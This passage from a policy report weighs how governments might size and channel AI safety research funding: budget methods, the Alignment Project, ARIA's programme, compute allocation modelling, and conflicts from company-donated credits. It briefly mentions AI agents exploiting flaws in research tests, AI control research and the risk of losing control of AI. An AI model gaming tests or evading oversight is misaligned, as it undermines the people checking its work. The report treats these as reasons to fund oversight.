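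The US result is harder to interpret. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government made this pledge in July 2026. One third of that would be about $1.7 billion, or 167 times CAISI's limit for 2026. But much of the pledge is likely to pay for using AI in other sciences, and an astronomer who uses AI to classify galaxies does not create a matching need for safety research. Kovac also reports that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. If officials relabelled ordinary science as AI research to protect it from cuts, the safety target would rise without a greater need for safety research.

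Companies would have even more room to choose their own definitions. A developer could count the team that trains its models to follow instructions as either safety staff or product staff. If half of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses went on research, one third of that research spending would be $2 billion, and an outsider would have trouble checking whether the company had spent it on safety.

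A share is therefore more useful for spotting underfunding than for setting a budget. A government that spends 1% of its AI research money on safety should have to explain why, but the one-third figure is a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of what the research would cost.

### A budget built up from tasks

The second method is to start with the work a government wants done, then add up the people, premises and computing it requires. For example, a government might want an institute with 100 researchers to test frontier models and study how to control them. The UK's institute is about this size, with more than 100 technical staff.

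The newest cost is the AI that researchers use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that comes to $552,000 a person, or about $55 million for 100 researchers. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project would pay for one year of AI use at that rate for about 14 researchers.

The table uses three sets of assumptions, explained below it. Apart from the OpenAI figures, they are illustrative.

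| Yearly cost, $ million | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, with overheads | 25 | 40 | 80 |
| 50 support staff | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI use by researchers | 5.5 | 55.2 | 102.6 |
| Secure premises and systems | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chips for running and testing models | 5.5 | 21.9 | 87.6 |
| **Total** | **51** | **137** | **300** |

Researchers cost $250,000, $400,000 or $800,000 each, including pensions, taxes and equipment. The highest figure applies if a government tries to compete with AI companies for senior people. Support staff, such as engineers, security officers and lawyers, cost $200,000 each.

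For AI use, the low case assumes a tenth of OpenAI's median, and the high case allows for a few very heavy users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. If 90 researchers used $2,400 a day and 10 used $23,000, the yearly bill would be $103 million, almost double the middle figure. Multiplying a median by the number of staff can badly underestimate the total when a few people use far more than the rest.

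An institute that handles unreleased models or information about pathogens needs guarded rooms, separate networks and staff to run them. The cost depends heavily on what the government already owns.

Researchers need their own chips to study a model's internal workings and to test models they cannot send to an outside company. The three cases assume 250, 1,000 and 4,000 H100 chips, rented all year at $2.50 an hour each. A permanent institute might do better to buy the chips, since 1,000 of them cost about $30 million.

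AI use is 40% of the middle budget, so the total depends heavily on whether the OpenAI figure applies elsewhere. There are several reasons to doubt that it does. Customers pay list prices, but running the models probably costs OpenAI less. Its researchers also build models, which may take more computing than evaluating them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used its coding agent, but that use outside the company was lower and more uneven. Government staff may also be unable to send classified material to a commercial service.

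Other evidence suggests that $55 million could soon be too low. Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values this use at list prices and finds that it has recently doubled about once a month. Three more doublings would take the institute's bill from $55 million to about $442 million a year. That pace cannot last long, but a budget request written in April for a year that starts in October could be far too low or far too high.

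Free access would shift this cost to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the UK's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million of model credits, more than the AI Security Institute's extra £120 million. Credits are a reasonable way to pay for vaccine work, but they are riskier for an institute that tests the donors' models, because the donors could withdraw its largest resource after a critical report. Such an institute should have enough money of its own to pay for the AI it uses.

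The task method is the best of the three for setting an agency's budget, because a sceptical committee can dispute each line. But a precise estimate can still be wrong if the list doesn't contain the right tasks. An institute that needs 100 researchers to test five companies' models may need many more if it also has to study open-weight models or develop ways to inspect foreign data centres. Officials who write the task list also have an interest in making it long.

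### How much the field can absorb

Absorptive capacity is how much money a research field can spend well in a given period. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and can recruit and train 30% more in a year. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, the field can use $650 million the following year. Giving it twice as much would mostly raise salaries and fund weaker projects, because the number of good researchers would be the same.

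Private funders have been testing this limit. Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder of AI safety research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how fast its commitments for technical safety, security and building up the field have grown:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
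| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. These are promises, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. The field will therefore spend less than $1 billion of this money in 2026.

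The largest grant went to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI reliably do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is 16 times what CAISI could spend in 2026 and almost exactly the same as the UK institute's extra £120 million. Coefficient Giving confirmed the money six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution.

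Coefficient Giving's sixfold growth in two years is strong evidence that safety research can use more money. It is weaker evidence that the money is funding good research, since many of the grants are too recent to have produced results. Coefficient Giving also has an interest in presenting its expansion as a success, but it acknowledges two limits: it lacks the staff to assess more grants, and there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Hiring more grantmakers would fix the first shortage within months, but training researchers to fix the second takes longer.

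AI is changing the calculation because it lets researchers spend much more without hiring anyone. On the middle assumptions in the table, the 1,300 researchers in the earlier example would cost about $1.8 billion a year instead of $650 million. Resolution plans to use AI for part of its theoretical work and wants large amounts of computing to do so. The value of this spending depends on how much good research the AI produces.

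A government can also go wrong if it treats absorptive capacity as fixed. A field with few researchers can absorb little money, but it may have few researchers because nobody paid for them. Coefficient Giving values money now more highly than money in two years because, it says, organisations need time to hire and plan. Waiting for the field to grow before funding it would be a mistake, though a very large first budget could also be a mistake.

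### Whether private money makes public money unnecessary

If one foundation can commit $1 billion in a year, a finance minister may see little need to add to it. More may be coming. Resolution expects large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and, once Anthropic goes public, from people who made money there. Private funders are also faster than governments. Coefficient Giving, for example, approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after first discussing it.

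This is a good reason for governments not to copy what private funders already do well, but it does little to weaken the case for public testing. A foundation cannot order a company to hand over a model, and a regulator that relied on a private charity for evidence would have to accept the charity's priorities. Donations that come from AI companies' shares would also rise and fall with the industry that the research is meant to check. Because so much of the private money comes from one organisation, several research groups could close at once if it changed its mind, including Resolution, which has no other funder yet.

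Governments should therefore spend first on what private money cannot easily buy, such as regulators' technical staff, tests that use classified information and verification methods that rival states would trust. They can then support independent research in areas that large private funders have not funded.

### From a total to a yearly request

An institute cannot usefully spend a full budget before it has hired its researchers. On the middle assumptions, premises and chips cost about $32 million a year regardless of staff numbers, and each researcher adds about $1.05 million, including support staff and AI use. The institute would need about $74 million a year with 40 researchers, $106 million with 70 and $137 million with 100.

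Under the same assumptions, Obernolte's $100 million would support about 65 researchers, while $20 million would not cover the premises and chips. Under the low-cost assumptions, $20 million would support about 23 researchers. CAISI can operate with somewhat less money than a new institute because NIST already has laboratories and administrators.

A legislature could authorise the full $137 million, appropriate $74 million for the first year, and provide the rest as the institute filled its posts, much as Coefficient Giving has done with Resolution. It would also learn from the first year's bills how much the institute's researchers spend on AI, which is the most uncertain number in the budget. If they used only a tenth as much AI as OpenAI's researchers, the institute would need about $87 million a year at full size instead of $137 million.

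## Spending public money on safety research

A government can fund safety research by hiring researchers, giving grants, running a large programme with one technical goal, offering a prize, providing computing power, or pooling its money with other countries. Each method suits some kinds of work better than others.

| Channel | What it suits | Time to start | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute staff | Tests of unreleased models, and work with classified information | Months to hire and clear each person | Companies withhold models, or a new government changes the institute's job |
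| Grants | Many independent ideas, including ones officials would not think of | Four to seven months from call to award | Reviewers pick safe projects, and small teams run out of cash |
| Directed programme | A tool that several teams have to build together | A year or more | AI overtakes the plan |
| Prize | A clear goal that judges can test | Months to launch, then a year or two for results | Contestants work to the test, and poorer teams cannot enter |
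| Shared computing | University researchers with ideas but few chips | Months with existing machines, years with new ones | Other fields use up the computing time |
| Pooled fund | Countries too small to run their own programme | Months, if one country does the administration | Partners pay only for their own researchers |

### Grants pooled across countries

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund for research on making AI do what people intend and keeping it under human control. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million from partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities. Australia's institute, OpenAI and Microsoft joined later and helped bring the total to £27 million.

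The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Only about one applicant in 13 succeeded, and most of the rejections came at the shortlisting stage. The institute's *How to apply* allowed a week for shortlisting. If two people each spent half an hour on every application, that would take 20 reviewers a full working week.

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with an assigned expert. AISI planned to decide in November 2025. Ministers announced the grants on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Private funders can be faster. Astralis Foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks in its $10 million call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative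 AI*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave between £50,000 and £1 million per project and can also provide cloud computing and expert help. The grants reached people a testing institute would be unlikely to employ, such as economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system in check. However, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a progress report, so a small start-up has to pay its first wages from other funds. Paying the first quarter in advance would cost AISI little and let it choose from more teams.

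Partners can keep control of their own contributions. Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, reports that Canada's programme is funding projects by four Canadian researchers. Finance ministries like such arrangements because the money stays in the country. But if every partner did the same, they would share the work of selecting projects but not much money, and a good team from a country with no funder would gain little.

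Pooling funds matters most to governments that cannot test models themselves, though free tools can help such governments even without a joint budget. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in institutions. Several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free, open-source software for running evaluations.

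Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should not become a research funder, because this could overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. For a fund of this size, the burden looks manageable. If an expert spent one day a week for four weeks with each of the 101 shortlisted teams, and half a day a month with each of the 60 winners, the work would take about three full-time staff in a year. A fund ten times larger would need its own staff.

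In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems, a quarter of it from Coefficient Giving. The NSF awarded $10.9 million that autumn and took a second round of applications in January 2024. As of spring 2025, nobody had drafted a proposal for Congress to set aside more. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving, on its own, offered $40 million for technical safety research. A single call for proposals can start a doctoral student on safety research, but it doesn't give the student reason to expect a job in the field afterwards.

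### A large programme that changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research for the UK government. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that AI could run physical systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. Some teams would build tools for describing a system and checking proofs about it, one team would train specialised AI to use those tools, and others would apply the results.

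ARIA intended to choose one team for the AI training. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for that work, and ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) schedules it from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for.

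ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a second cancellation, in which the agency dropped the next round of work on physical systems and moved to cybersecurity. ARIA concluded that the original plan was wrong to assume that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over. Work on tools continued, and ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists active teams at Oxford, York and elsewhere.

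The plan went out of date, but ARIA managed the programme well and avoided spending almost a third of the budget on something developers were likely to build anyway. Dalrymple says he had not realised that stopping so late was possible until a colleague suggested it. A ministry that had promised to award a contract might have gone ahead. Other large programmes could copy this by releasing money in stages and letting the director end any stage early. ARIA now reviews applications for its cybersecurity work every quarter and may make no awards in a given quarter, which removes the pressure to fund a weak project to use up a budget.

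### Prizes and shared computing

A prize works when judges can recognise success. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA had teams build AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what the systems should find. The finalists' systems found 77% of the flaws and repaired 61%, and the winning team received $4 million. Because prize money comes only after the work is done, DARPA had earlier given seven small companies $1 million each to take part.

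Much of safety research has no known answers to check results against. For example, nobody can score a method for controlling a model that does not exist yet. The UK's October 2026 package includes a £15 million prize, but Reuters reports that it is for using AI on public policy problems, starting with healthcare, so it should not count as safety funding.

Shared computing helps researchers who have ideas but cannot afford to test them. The NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with computing from government agencies and companies, and chose the first 35 projects that May. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put NAIRR into law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, warned that otherwise advanced AI research might happen only inside large companies, Roll Call reports.

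NAIRR serves AI research in general, so a legislature that wants it to support safety has to reserve part of it. The task force that designed the resource estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A tenth of that would be $43 million a year, over four times what CAISI, the US testing centre, could spend in 2026. A House draft would also let NAIRR accept donated money, services and property, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Donated computing lets work start sooner, but a safety researcher who relies on it may hesitate to criticise the donor.

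### What money does not buy

A government institute's staff can do work that no grant recipient could, if companies let them see unreleased models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official explaining the request, "Because they're American companies", and reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

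The US dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had gone 17 days without new models. A larger budget would not have shortened the wait, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. That would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate, though they might delay a British release if the US government objected.

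Unreleased models and dangerous biological information also need secure computing, and a university cluster open to hundreds of users is not secure enough. Preparing a secure site takes a government much longer than buying the chips for it.

Pay is a harder problem in the US than in the UK. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. PolicyRisk reports that Obernolte's bill would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

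Without a cap, an agency could use special salaries for managers, and colleagues on ordinary pay might resent it. But a cap of 15 is low for the work Congress has in mind. On the middle assumptions in the previous section, the $100 million a year that Obernolte also proposed would support about 65 researchers, and at least 50 of them would have to accept ordinary federal pay, which stops at just under $200,000. The centre could end up with money it couldn't spend well on staff. The wider House draft would provide $300 million over three years and let the centre pay above the usual limits, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps exceed the proposed increases. A limit on the total paid in special salaries would control the cost better than a limit on the number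 of people who receive them.

AISI has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than companies. It advertises priority access to top models and a structure that lets it operate like a start-up. If people join partly for the access, AISI could also have lost staff in a longer interruption than September's.

Hiring takes time even after candidates accept. In September 2026, about 250 prospective recruits to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, were waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta (2026). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025) supported a bill on hiring AI experts, arguing that private employers hire faster and pay more. An institute can reduce the delay by starting recruits on unclassified work while they wait.

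People also want to know who will be in charge. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. This turnover would give a candidate with a secure company job good reason to wait.

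### When companies contribute

The government is putting £165 million into the UK's new biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits, which could exceed the government's share.

The credits are worth less than they appear. Researchers can spend them only on the donors' models, and not, for example, on a biologist's salary. Companies also usually value credits at the price customers pay. If running the models costs a third of that price, £200 million of credits costs the donors about £67 million.

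The donated credits also give the laboratory a conflict of interest. Its scientists may be among the first to notice that a donor's model gives dangerous help to someone making a pathogen, but publishing that finding could hurt the company that supplies their main research tool. AISI faces similar pressure even though it does not receive the credits, because ministers who depend on the companies for one programme have a reason to avoid a quarrel with them over another.

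Refusing the credits would slow work on vaccines and detection, so it makes more sense to accept them on written terms. The companies should commit to supplying credits for a fixed period, have no say over what the laboratory publishes, and agree not to inspect its queries, which could reveal sensitive research. The laboratory should also keep enough cash to switch suppliers. If it used £50 million of credits a year, a six-month reserve would cost £25 million, or 15% of the government's contribution.

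The Alignment Project has a simpler conflict to resolve. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects receive grants, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. But the rules of the first round, before OpenAI joined, let each funder score applications by its own criteria. AISI could fix this by barring AI companies from scoring applications.

### What automation changes

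According to ARIA, AI agents now write software far faster than engineers can, but people's ability to check it has not kept up. Safety research could develop the same imbalance. Agents can try many possible fixes for a failure if they can test whether each one works, but they would be less useful for failures that nobody knows how to measure.

Choosing which research is worth doing is harder to automate, because there is no set of correct answers to check the choices against. Before relying on a model for this, a funder could ask it to choose between pairs of past proposals and compare its choices with those of experts. The test would need many pairs, because with only 100 the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and a model that agreed with the experts 60% of the time might be doing no better than chance.

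Human reviewers often make mistakes too, but a funder can reduce these by using several reviewers. If three people each choose correctly 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Three models at 60% would reach only about 65%. Real reviewers share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, since the proposals experts prefer may not lead to better research.

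When research becomes cheaper to produce but not to check, a funder should spend a larger share of its money on checking. Suppose a result costs $95,000 to produce and $5,000 to check, with the $5,000 paying for about three days of an experienced researcher's time. With $10 million, a funder gets 100 checked results and spends 5% of its money on review. If AI agents cut the cost of producing a result to $5,000, the same money pays for 1,000 checked results, but half of it goes on review. If the funder kept review at 5%, it would have 1,900 results and could check only 100 of them.

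If a research problem has a reliable test, extra money should go mainly to computing and to people who check that the AI agents have not exploited a flaw in the test. Otherwise, it should go to researchers who can define the problem and to panels that choose between proposals. Cutting junior posts because agents can do the routine work would be short-sighted, since the people who will review research in five years need to learn how to do it now.

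### Where safety compute could come from

Frontier developers own much of the compute that safety researchers would like to use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can make a developer move compute into safety research. That compute must come from serving customers or from capability research, which makes AI models more powerful.

At full speed, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Its total compute doubles every six months, and its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. The chance that people lose control depends on how long they spend at each level of capability and how many steps they take. Safety knowledge lowers the danger from both. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting the services customers lose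 and delaying no milestone by more than 12 months.

Suppose the regulator triples safety's share to 15%. In the model, the value of customer services and the speed of capability research each rise with the square root of the compute they receive. This gives the following results:

- **Taking the ten points from customers** cuts the value of their services by about 12% (√(35/45) = 0.88). Every milestone arrives on its original date.
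- **Taking them from capability research** slows it by about 11% (√(40/50) = 0.89) and moves the finish from month 18 to about month 19.3. Customers keep their current share but wait longer for better models. Safety researchers get more time, while society spends more time exposed to each level of danger.

Whether to take compute only from customers or also from capability research depends on what happens to the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end. If customers can use all of them, their share of compute rises from 45% to 95%. A delay then harms them a lot, so it is better to take the compute from customers during the 18 months. If customers can use none of them, a delay harms them little, and capability research should contribute too. In the baseline, the better choice changes when customers end up with 63.5% of compute.

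The case for taking compute from capability research grows as the regulator asks for more, because customers who have already lost much of their compute value the rest more highly. When the permitted loss of services reaches 34.5%, up from 11.5% in the baseline, capability research is the cheaper source whatever customers can use. It is also cheaper if it starts with more than 64% of compute. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. In the model, capability research is the cheaper source for a developer like that.

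Gan also finds that safety research should get a larger share of compute early on, relative to customers, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer. Using customers' compute this way reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51% in one scenario, and from 25% to 14% in another. These figures depend on assumed risks and an assumed benefit from safety research, so they can't be used to predict what a real programme would achieve.

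No government now has the powers this model gives its regulator. A public fund that rents chips on the open market adds to safety research but cannot choose which other users give up that computing. The advice to spend early is also hard to follow because institutes hire slowly. AI agents could use the computing before staff arrive, though mainly on problems that already have a good test.

### How a funded programme goes wrong

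**The work mainly advances capabilities.** ARIA plans to release its proof-checking tools publicly, and Dalrymple expects frontier developers to train their next models on them. Because a model cannot easily cheat a proof checker, this training should make models better at writing provably correct software, but it may also make them better at finding flaws to attack. The work could still be worthwhile if it protects power and water systems, but a funder should decide that before making the award. It can ask whether a developer would pay for the work anyway because it improves a product. In Gan's tests, a regulator loses little by fixing safety's share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities.

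Monthly milestones favour projects that can report steady, measurable progress, and AI agents will make such projects look even better value. A funder could reserve a quarter of its money for problems with no agreed test, such as how to oversee AI that is better at research than its overseers. It could fund those teams for two or three years and have a panel judge their reasoning as well as their results.

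**Political decisions change publicly funded programmes.** CAISI kept most of its work when the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, but a later executive order threatened its role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. It also became unclear whether CAISI could share its findings with the public. A law can protect an institute's existence and require it to publish, though Congress can still cut its budget. The UK law that created ARIA stops ministers from dissolving it for ten years, but ARIA's directors can still cancel work within weeks, which suits a fast-changing field.

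### What to check after one year and three

Safety research may take years to prevent any harm, so a funder needs earlier signs of whether its money is working.

| Subject | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How many days before release testers received each frontier model | Share of frontier models tested before release |
| Hiring | Share of posts filled, and days from offer to first day at work | Share of senior researchers who have stayed |
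| Speed | Days from application deadline to first payment | Whether successful projects received further money without a gap |
| Quality | Share of main results that an independent team has rerun | Share that still hold on the newest models |
| Use | Outside bodies that have agreed to try a method | Methods that a regulator, institute or developer uses regularly |
| Independence | Share of money and computing that comes from companies under test | Critical findings published about donors, and how the donors responded |
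| Capabilities | Share of projects assessed for this risk before the award | Whether developers used the work mainly to make models more powerful |

The funder should set targets before the first award, when it does not yet know which ones it will miss. An institute might aim to fill 70% of its posts in a year and have outsiders rerun the experiments behind half of its main results. Some projects should fail, and if every grant has met its milestones after three years, the reviewers were probably too cautious.

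None of these measures shows whether the reviewers chose well, because nobody sees what the rejected teams would have done with a grant. A small lottery could help. A funder with a shortlist like the Alignment Project's could award 50 grants on merit, then draw ten more at random from the next 20 proposals. Three years later, it could compare the ten teams that won the draw with the ten that lost, and compare both groups with the 50 that reviewers preferred. Ten teams per group are too few to prove much, but several countries using the same method over a few rounds would learn whether a grant changes what a team achieves and whether their reviewers can recognise good research.
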